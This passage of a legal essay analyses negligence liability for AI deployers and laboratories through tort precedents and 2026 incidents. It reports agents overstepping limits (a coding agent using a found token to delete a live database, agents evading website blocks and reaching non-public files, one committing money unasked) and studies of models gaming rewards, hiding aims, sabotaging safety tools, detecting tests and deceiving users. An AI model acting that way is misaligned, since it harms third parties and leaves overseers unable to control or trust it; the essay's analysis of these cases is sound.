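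The ruling therefore does not establish how much a careful company must know about its AI, but part of the reasoning would fit a negligence case well. The judges found that Google could compare an overview with the web pages it was based on, at least by some automatic means, and that it had not done so even after the publishers complained. The system's opacity also counted against Google. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that removing one false answer was not enough, because a black-box system might generate a similar one at any time.

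Other German courts have been less severe. On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court held that Google was not itself using a perfume maker's trademarks when its overviews mentioned cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz points out that those overviews stayed close to the search results, whereas those in the Munich case contained claims that appeared in no source. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google might be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal the Munich ruling. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) notes that Google, in its public response, repeated that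 people can "dig deeper and verify".

### Where checking runs out

Schwartz and Moffatt could both have found the truth online, but only Schwartz had to check what a chatbot told him, because he was a professional who chose the tool and passed its output on to a judge. Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own rules. The airline had chosen the chatbot, knew the correct answer and could have tested for the mistake once on behalf of all its customers.

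A lawyer who looks up every case a chatbot cites needs to know very little about the system, because the check works however the chatbot produced the citation. But it catches only errors that show up when the brief is compared with the cases it cites. If the chatbot leaves out the leading case against the client, every citation may be genuine and the lawyer could still lose. Finding the omission requires separate research, which is much of the work the lawyer hoped to avoid.

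Sometimes a system produces too many outputs for people to check. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes and calculates that, at five trillion searches a year, this would be 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That assumes every search produces an overview, so the true figure is lower, but even 160 a second would be far more than human reviewers could handle.

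Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives 50,000 answers a month and 1% are wrong. An employee who checks 1,000 at random will find about ten mistakes, from which the retailer can estimate that between roughly 0.5% and 1.8% of all answers are wrong. But about 490 other customers will still have received a wrong answer. To protect customers, the retailer has to use what it learns from the sample. If most of the mistakes are about refunds, it can have the chatbot respond to refund questions by displaying the policy instead of composing an answer.

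Software can compare every answer with the policy before a customer sees it. If it catches 90% of the mistakes, 50 wrong answers a month reach customers instead of 500. The retailer then needs to know how often the checking software fails, and whether it tends to miss the mistakes the chatbot tends to make. Schwartz's question to ChatGPT about *Varghese* is the extreme case, because he was using the system that made the mistake to check for it.

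Other outputs come too fast or are too difficult to check, and the less a deployer can check during use, the more it needs to know about the system's behaviour beforehand. A doctor who uses AI to interpret for a Portuguese-speaking patient can't tell whether it has turned "I stopped taking the tablets" into "I take the tablets". By the time anyone compares a recording with the translation, the doctor may have written the prescription. So the hospital has to have bilingual staff test the tool on realistic consultations before doctors use it, and it may decide to keep a human interpreter for decisions about medicines.

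### Whether a warning is enough

Unlike the overview in the Munich case, the chatbot in the Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) carried a warning. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the plaintiffs had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the accusation. She also found no evidence of negligence, because Walters had not shown what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

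*Walters* is the best authority here for a company that relies on warnings, but its facts were unusually favourable. The only reader of the chatbot's answer was a journalist who had a copy of the lawsuit and knew about the tool's faults. A warning is much less useful to someone who has no practical way to check the answer, or who uses the tool because the company advertised it as a quick source of answers.

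A warning that the system may be wrong is also useless to outsiders. Schneier mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A notice telling searchers to check the summary might persuade some to do so, but MacIsaac would still suffer if others believed the summary. Likewise, a sticker in the lorry's cab reading "the gate system may make mistakes" would not help the cyclist if the driver pulled out anyway.

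Under English law, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or personal injury, even against people who read it. For other kinds of loss, the notice has to be reasonable or fair. A warning can still affect whether the business was careless if it changes what people do.

General warnings seldom help much. "AI can make mistakes" appears under so many answers that people stop noticing it, and it doesn't tell them which answer to doubt. A warning such as "This assistant often gets bereavement fares wrong, so call us before you book" is much more useful, but an airline that posts it may have to explain why it lets the chatbot answer questions about bereavement fares at all. A deployer that knows enough to write a specific warning often knows enough to fix the problem or switch off that part of the service.

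Like human review, a warning is a precaution, and a deployer can measure whether it works. If an airline puts a link to its fare policy under every chatbot answer and can see from its records that only 2% of customers open it, the airline cannot reasonably count on customers to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

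## A master key and a deleted database

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody relies on it, which leaves some chance to check it. An AI agent can run commands, send messages or delete files before anyone has looked at what it is doing. A deployer that gives an agent access to its computer systems is like an employer who gives a new employee the keys. American judges have considered how much that employer should find out about the employee first.

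### The apartment manager

In August 1978, Skyline Builders hired Dennis Graffice to manage the Driftwood Apartments in Minnesota and gave him a passkey to all 198 flats. About six weeks later, he raped one of the tenants, Stephanie Ponticas, at knifepoint. He was on parole after a prison sentence in Colorado for armed robbery and burglary, but Skyline did not know this. In *Ponticas v. KMS Investments* (1983), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a jury's verdict that Skyline and the building's owner had been negligent in hiring him.

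Negligent hiring is the employer's own carelessness in choosing someone, and it is separate from an employer's liability for what employees do at work. An employer is negligent if it knew, or should have known, that the person was unfit for the job. The more harm an unfit employee could do, the more the employer must investigate. Slight care might be enough when hiring a yardman, but not when hiring someone who will have a key to people's homes. The judges relied on *Kendall v. Gore Properties* (1956). In that case, according to *Torts-Negligence-Liability of Employer for Employee's Misconduct*, a manager hired a complete stranger to paint inside an apartment building and, on the plaintiff's evidence, did not require references.

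Skyline had run credit checks and contacted the owner of a building Graffice had helped to look after and a car wash where he had worked for three months. But it did not follow up several warning signs. Graffice had described his criminal record as "traffic tickets" on the application form. He had almost no work history for the previous five years, and his two references were his mother and sister. When its first choice turned the job down, Skyline gave Graffice and his wife 20 minutes to accept and made no further checks.

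The Supreme Court of Minnesota refused to make employers check every applicant's criminal record, partly because such a rule would keep reformed offenders out of work. An employer with other good reasons to think an applicant reliable need not look for a record, and it is not liable for missing what a reasonable investigation would not have revealed. A private investigator might have missed the Colorado convictions, since Graffice had not mentioned living there, but the judges thought that even an unsuccessful attempt to find them would have helped the employers' case considerably. Graffice also testified that he would have withdrawn his application if anyone had asked him to sign a release of his record, so asking might have protected the tenants.

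The employers argued that the rape was unforeseeable because Graffice had no record of sexual crimes. The majority replied that a person with a history of violence could foreseeably commit a different violent crime. Two judges dissented. Justice Scott thought that failing to look up a record did not make a rape foreseeable, and he wondered whether an employer that had found this record and hired Graffice anyway would also have been negligent. Under the majority's reasoning, it probably would have been, at least if the job came with a passkey.

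Skyline could also have reduced the danger by controlling the key. BCREA, British Columbia's real estate association, describes a case in which a court found a property manager negligent partly for failing to supervise access to master passkeys. A landlord that keeps the passkey in a locked office and sends a second person on each visit can safely know less about the caretaker.

### Dangerous animals and unfit instruments

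An animal keeper's liability also depends on what the keeper knew about the animal's behaviour. In *May v Burdett* (1846), an English court held a man liable for a bite from his monkey because he had kept it after learning that it was dangerous. The victim did not have to prove that the man had guarded it carelessly. The rule about tame animals that Earl mentioned in *Losee v. Buchanan* survives in section 509 of the second Restatement of Torts, which also covers a keeper who only has reason to know of the animal's abnormal tendency. England's Animals Act 1971 generally makes the keeper of an animal from an ordinarily harmless species liable only if the keeper actually knew of the tendency.

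None of these rules requires anyone to know why the animal bites. Although they were written for animals, they would fit an AI system with one unusual, known dangerous tendency fairly well. They fit less well if the tendency is common. If many AI agents exceed their instructions, doing so is not abnormal for their kind, and the closer comparison is the stable's gentle horse, which ordinary negligence law covered.

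Under Section 307 of the same Restatement, a person is negligent if they use an instrumentality, "whether a human being or a thing", that they know or should know is so incompetent, inappropriate or defective that using it creates an unreasonable risk to others. A tool may be inappropriate without being defective. For example, a coding agent might be good at writing test programs but unfit to hold a password to a company's live records.

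Negligent entrustment is a related claim against someone who supplies a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it. A typical case is a haulage firm that lends a lorry to a driver it knows is drunk. Giving an AI agent a password is similar, but the agent is not legally a person, so section 307 is the more natural basis for a claim.

### Nine seconds in April

Car-rental businesses use software from PocketOS, a small company, to handle bookings, payments and customer records. According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS lost its live database on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

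According to Crane, the company was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that programmers use for testing, when it came across a login credential that did not match. It searched for another and, in an unrelated file, found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also let its holder delete data held by Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume containing the live database in nine seconds.

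The backups disappeared with the volume, and the latest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Railway's chief executive had restored it within half an hour of speaking to Crane.

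When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A negligence claim can still be based on what the agent did, which nobody disputes.

Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab pointed out that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, though he conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. His reply answers only part of Crane's complaint, because the narrower tokens limited which projects a program could reach but apparently not what it could do there. A token made for managing web addresses might still have been able to delete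 a volume in the same project.

They also disagreed about backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume would delete all of its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway's account. Still, PocketOS could not restore the data on its own, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway had not told Crane whether recovery was possible.

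Railway knew that customers might delete data by accident. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab had announced that customers would have 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, and had blamed such accidents on tools rather than on users' lack of skill. But this delay applied only to deletions made through Railway's dashboard. A command sent by a program, as here, took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to those commands after the incident. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, but the dashboard delay already existed before the incident, which shows that the precaution was practical.

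In *Agent Security*, Cursor also tells users that AI can behave unexpectedly, that commands need their approval by default, and that its list of pre-approved commands is not a security guarantee. It had published much the same advice before the incident. Crane's account doesn't make clear whether PocketOS had kept approval switched on, which could matter a great deal in court. If PocketOS had switched it off, it had given up a safeguard that Cursor recommended. Otherwise, either somebody approved the deletion or Cursor's control failed.

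Crane also cites Cursor's December 2025 admission of a critical bug, made after an agent ran commands even though the user had told it to run nothing. The admission would help a claim against Cursor. It would also help PocketOS's customers argue that PocketOS had notice, since it was public four months before the deletion.

Anthropic had described this kind of failure more closely. Its system card for Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's tested abilities and known misbehaviour, warned that the model sometimes took unauthorised steps to get around impossible tasks, even when its instructions discouraged this. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another warning about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that search for other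 credentials after a login error and mistake shared resources for test ones, which is very nearly what happened at PocketOS.

### What PocketOS had to know

If one of the rental firms sued PocketOS for negligence, PocketOS could argue that it used a leading model, gave it explicit safety rules, and relied on reputable suppliers, as the paper company did with its boiler. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

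After *Baker*, a small software company might be excused for not reading a system card more than a hundred pages long. The company would have less excuse for not reading Cursor's short page of security advice, since it was using Cursor to write the software it sold. It could have learned from that page that the agent might behave unexpectedly and could read files without approval. A careful programmer would conclude that the agent might use any password it could read.

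PocketOS also needed to know where it had stored its tokens, what they could do, and whether it could recover its data if the volume disappeared. These are facts about its own systems, and finding them out requires no understanding of Claude. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary for programmers, objects both to the powers Railway gave its tokens and to PocketOS's decision to store one with its code. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access.

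A backup held by a different company is the easiest missing precaution to defend. Suppose PocketOS gives its agent 2,000 tasks a year, and that losing three months of data would cost its customers $300,000. A separate nightly backup costs $1,000 a year and would reduce the loss to $10,000. If p is the chance that a single task ends with the agent deleting the live data, the backup prevents expected losses each year of

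2,000 × p × $290,000.

This is more than the backup costs if p is above about one in 580,000. PocketOS could hardly have measured a rate that low. By the 3/n rule, it would have needed about 1.7 million test tasks without a deletion to be confident that the backup was not worth buying. Buying the backup without knowing p is much cheaper than running those tests.

The defence that worked in *Roe* would not have helped PocketOS much either. The anaesthetist in *Roe* had no reason to use a cheap dye, but companies had good reasons to keep separate backups long before AI agents existed. In 2024, Google's cloud service deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, which would have lost all the data it stored there if it had not kept a backup with another company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024).

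Keeping the token away from the agent would have taken even less effort. PocketOS can reply that it did not know the token was so powerful and that Railway gave no warning. That is a reasonable defence for not foreseeing how bad the consequences could be, but a weaker one for leaving the token where an agent doing unrelated work could find it. On these facts, a court would probably find the missing backup easier to criticise than the misplaced token.

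Requiring approval might also have prevented the deletion, because the command contained the word "volumeDelete" and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But people who approve hundreds of commands stop reading them closely. Anthropic found that users of its own coding tool approve 93% of requests, though most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones get through. A month before the incident, Anthropic launched an alternative in which a second AI model reviews the commands, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026) reported. In Anthropic's tests, that reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

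Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that automatic review later matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic sells the tool, but the result fits what psychologists have found about people supervising reliable machines. Either kind of review may be enough for a company that can restore its data in an hour, but a company with data it cannot replace needs other protection as well.

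Limiting access works less well when the agent needs the access to do its job. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The agent had to contact people to arrange meetings, and restoring a backup cannot undo a promise that someone has already read. The man could have required approval before the agent agreed to spend money, but he needed to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions to see why that was necessary.

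### When the only loss is money

A rental firm that proved PocketOS careless might still recover nothing in negligence, because it had lost money without any injury or property damage. *Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin* (1973) is the usual English example of this economic loss rule. Contractors carelessly cut a cable and left a steel factory without electricity. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for the lost profit on four further melts that the power cut prevented, because that loss did not result from damage to the metal.

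Denning, who was in the majority, worried that a single power cut could produce an enormous number of claims. A deleted database could do the same, because rental firms lose bookings, their customers miss appointments, and hotels lose guests. The American argument that businesses can deal with such losses in their contracts applies better to the rental firms, which had chosen PocketOS as a supplier, than to a traveller at the counter who had never heard of it.

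The rental firms could argue that their records were property and that PocketOS had damaged them. English judges have been reluctant to treat data like a physical object. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a company could not keep possession of an electronic database as security for a debt. American judges have disagreed about whether lost data counts as physical damage under insurance policies. Even if the argument succeeded, the data was recovered, so the firms would be claiming mainly for losses from one weekend.

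They would have a better chance in contract. English law generally implies a promise of reasonable care and skill when a business supplies a service, so a court might still have to decide what PocketOS should have known. But software companies often cap their liability in their standard terms. If the database had held records of hospital patients' allergies and a patient had died because a doctor could not see them, the economic loss rule would not block a negligence claim, even though PocketOS's mistakes would have been the same.

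Ramakrishnan would relax the rule for AI models that cause economic or emotional harm by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The proposal mainly concerns developers, and it is unclear whether it would cover this deletion. Using a password found in someone else's file resembles a deliberate wrong, but deleting live data believed to be test data looks more like a mistake.

### How far an agent resembles an employee

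The judges considered what Graffice had done before, what Skyline had asked him, and what the passkey allowed him to do. They did not expect Skyline to read his mind. A court can consider the same kinds of evidence about a deployer and its agent, so the model's opacity does not prevent it from finding the deployer negligent.

An employer may have years of an applicant's work history, whereas a new model has been in use for only weeks or months. But developers test their models more heavily than any employer tests an applicant. Anthropic based its main behavioural scores for Opus 4.6 on about 100,000 queries, though it warned that these were bound to miss some very rare failures. It also found that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, which may have made it behave slightly better in the tests. Job applicants also behave better at interviews, which is partly why employers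 ask for references.

Copies of a model also share their faults in a way that employees do not. Suppose one caretaker in a hundred is dangerous. A company that hires 50 independently has about a 40% chance of hiring at least one dangerous one. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a company that runs 50 copies of the same model has only a 1% chance of running any dangerous copies, but if it does, all 50 will have the same fault. One company's accident can also put other companies on notice. Other landlords could learn nothing about their own caretakers from Graffice's crimes, but after the PocketOS deletion, every company using a similar coding agent had reason to check which passwords the agent could reach.

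An agent can change faster than an employee. Aaron Hall's *Negligent Retention Supervision* explains that Minnesota recognises separate claims for negligent hiring, retention and supervision, which depend partly on when the employer learned of the problem. A software update makes these stages harder to separate, because the deployer may suddenly have a different model or different safeguards. In *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor user, Boudreaux, complained that approving one command with a box already ticked had changed the approval setting for all later commands. Cursor replied that the change was intentional but accepted that it was not clear enough. A deployer that relies on approval therefore has to check that it is still on after an update.

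The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs is also awkward to apply, because an AI agent cannot commit a tort. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", a trip the employee takes for their own purposes and for which the employer is not liable. The comparison is strained in the PocketOS case, since the agent seems to have been trying to finish the company's work and no one has identified any purposes of its own. California has limited how much such arguments can help a deployer. Yao notes that a state law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

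The standard in *Ponticas* may even be too lenient for AI deployers. The judges limited the duty to investigate because former offenders need work and a chance to rebuild their lives, a reason that doesn't apply to software. A court could reasonably expect PocketOS to find out more about its agent than Skyline had to find out about Graffice, at least where the information was as easy to get as Cursor's page of security advice.

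## Frontier laboratories' own agents

PocketOS had to learn about its coding agent from other companies' documents, but a laboratory that runs its own model can read the agent's records, test the model however it likes, retrain it or switch it off. The laboratory has the expertise that *Borel* required of makers and also controls where the system works, so it has fewer excuses than any other deployer. Nevertheless, in 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers, and the laboratories sometimes took months to notice.

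### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's research team had an internal model research public spending on medicine. The agent worked on the live internet without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, publishes statistics.

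The site repeatedly blocked the agent's requests. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent got around the blocks, reached public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company began searching billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar cases. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the site had a security flaw.

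Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September and called it "obviously unacceptable". He objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it had wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also acknowledged breaches affecting the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full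 public glare*).

Australia would struggle to bring a negligence claim over this, because its main loss so far is the cost of investigating. The legal questions would be more serious if the same agent got into a hospital's computers.

OpenAI's failure to notice the breach may have mattered more than the breach itself. Noticing it on 19 June would have given the company a warning before its agents reached Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI also noticed that intrusion only well after the threat had been contained. The company's own records held evidence of both intrusions, so a court could treat OpenAI as having known what a reasonable review of those records would have revealed.

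### Anthropic's reports

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. The model had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations.

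Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than incidents it had disclosed over the summer. In those incidents, Claude was taking cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

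Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how hard it was to find every case. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

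Finding all four known incidents is fairly reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search, because a search that misses 30% of incidents would still do so about a quarter of the time.

### Why a model can pass its tests and still misbehave

Some behaviour is rare. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, so a laboratory that had tried 10,000 similar runs would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one, while an organisation that carried out a million could expect about twenty. The rate applies only to cybersecurity tests of that kind. The conditions were also unusual, because Claude had a real internet connection and instructions stating that it had none. That combination arose from a mistake in setting up a test, so someone designing a safety test would be unlikely to include it on purpose.

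A model may also detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model can do something similar without being programmed to, because it can learn to tell artificial situations from real ones during training. Anthropic ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through three invented scenarios in which a model might do something extreme, such as framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the model often remarked that it was in a test, and that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. Anthropic chose not to report them in full.

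Testing still has value. Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised some of its tests, but in a passage that Upstox quotes, Anthropic judged that this was not preventing it from learning about important problems. A model can also mistake a real system for a test. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and it may have interpreted signs of the real internet to fit that belief. A model that mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise may do more damage than one that behaves unusually well in a test.

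Finally, the system a laboratory tests may differ from the one people use. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a good test result for a public model would have been poor evidence about the agent. Updates, new tools and broader access after release can also make earlier test results poor evidence about a system.

The kind of task used in testing also matters. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to hide its aims and sabotage safety tools, though nobody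 had trained it to. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A deployer who had seen only the chat results would have wrongly concluded that the model would also behave well as an agent.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment that the company ran after the summer's incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 training environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) in which a model had cheated or could have cheated. It then placed the trained model in simulated versions of the incidents, where a second AI model produced the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training did not behave as badly,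 and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

The comparison with the model before training is good evidence that flawed training environments can cause this kind of behaviour. It doesn't show that they caused the real incidents, which Anthropic says it only suspects. Customers also can't use it to work out how often an ordinary model will misbehave. But a laboratory that knows which kind of training makes its models reckless knows something useful about the mechanism, even if it can't trace the reason for any single action. It can take the precaution of finding and repairing the flawed environments.

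Present methods can therefore measure how often a model misbehaves in particular conditions, and sometimes identify a cause, but they cannot rule out misbehaviour in other conditions. Measured rates depend heavily on the conditions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. When testers wrote the opening of a response and let the model continue, it acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases in one set of coding tests. The first figure is closer to ordinary use, although it leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

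Laboratories have to combine such findings into an overall judgment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". The conclusion is careful, but nobody could have measured that risk in a test.

### What the reports gave notice of

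OpenAI had good reason to know about the general danger before June 2026, partly because its main competitor had written about it. NDTV reported in February that Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without permission. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, assessed the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might misuse it. These documents concerned another company's models, so OpenAI could not have learned from them that its own agent would get into a Medicare website. But under *Borel*, a maker must have an expert's knowledge, and an expert in 2026 would have known that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

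OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company reviewed its own tests in response, found its first three incidents, and encouraged other laboratories to review theirs. A laboratory that has not searched its records since then would find it hard to explain why.

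Anthropic's August report would be very useful to a claimant. Anthropic traced the July incidents partly to two faults in its models, a tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in earlier system cards. In the report, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Dr Graham, in *Roe*, relied on one inspection because he believed that any dangerous crack would be visible, whereas Anthropic had published reasons to think its models might do damage if that one layer failed.

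Anthropic can reply that the layer failed at an outside partner, which had left the internet connection open by mistake. Under *Davie*, a business that relies on a reputable supplier is not negligent for missing defects it could not have found. But checking an environment for an internet connection is much easier than checking the hardness of steel, and Anthropic now wants testers to check for a connection before every evaluation.

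The same report says that during a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors as false alarms. A dismissed warning hurts a company's defense more than no warning, because it proves that the company received the information. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, and a court may see the freeze as evidence of care. Still, a lawyer advising another laboratory might conclude that it should publish less.

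Customers are in a different position. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, a researcher at Manifold Security, who argued that if OpenAI could not see its own agent getting into somebody else's system, other organisations should assume that they could not see theirs doing so either, unless they monitor what their agents actually do. Security companies have a commercial interest in recommending monitoring, but the reasoning is sound.

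A customer could answer that the worst incidents involved models without their normal safeguards. This is a fair point about hacking, because the safeguards in Anthropic's public models block prohibited cyber activity. It is weaker for the actions in the October report, because a filter for malicious code may well let an agent submit an official form, which is a normal task for an agent.

Even a business with a good excuse for not reading system cards would have trouble claiming that it had missed the Medicare breach, which a prime minister announced and newspapers in several countries covered. The breach showed that an agent that is refused access may look for another way in. A haulage firm that sends an agent to collect delivery times from its customers' websites therefore has reason to restrict which sites the agent can use and to check the agent's records, and it can do both without knowing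 anything about reinforcement learning.

### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day of its apology to Australia, OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Smalley and Greig attribute the decision to concerns about the model's tendency to deceive users deliberately. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

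OpenAI did not need to explain the deception to act on it, because the tests had shown how the model behaved and not releasing it was an effective precaution whatever the cause. If OpenAI had released the model and its lies had led to someone being hurt, a claimant could have used the test results to prove that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the deception.

The decision also weakens the old excuse that a developer has to release a model once it has built one. OpenAI showed that a leading laboratory can hold a model back and stay in business, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

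However, withholding a model from the public protects people only from public use. The Medicare agent ran on an internal model, and the people it affected had never been OpenAI's customers. A laboratory that finds a model too deceptive to sell still knows this when its own researchers use it, so continued internal use requires precautions suited to a system that may mislead its supervisors.

### How specifically harm must be foreseen

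An agent researching medicine prices might get into a hospital's server and leave behind a file that disrupts the prescribing system, causing a patient to receive a fatal overdose. The family would argue that laboratories knew agents could get into other people's computers and that this could hurt somebody. The laboratory would argue that no one could have predicted how a question about prices would lead to an overdose. Both descriptions of the harm are accurate, and the result may depend on which one the court uses.

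English and Scottish judges faced this problem long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, was severely burned. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a lamp burning a child was enough for liability, even though the explosion was unforeseeable. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had caused the accident in an unforeseeable way.

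The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. It did not splash anyone, but a minute or two later a chemical change in the cover made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. Careful people would have foreseen a splash, but nobody then knew that the cover could cause an eruption, so the employer was not liable.

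The difference between the two cases is better explained by what people knew about the source of the danger than by the injuries, since both victims were burned by something obviously hot. Everyone knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but the reaction in the cover was new. In 2020, an agent that hurt someone by breaking into a computer might have been more like the cover, but by the autumn of 2026, agents that exceed their authority were much more like the lamp.

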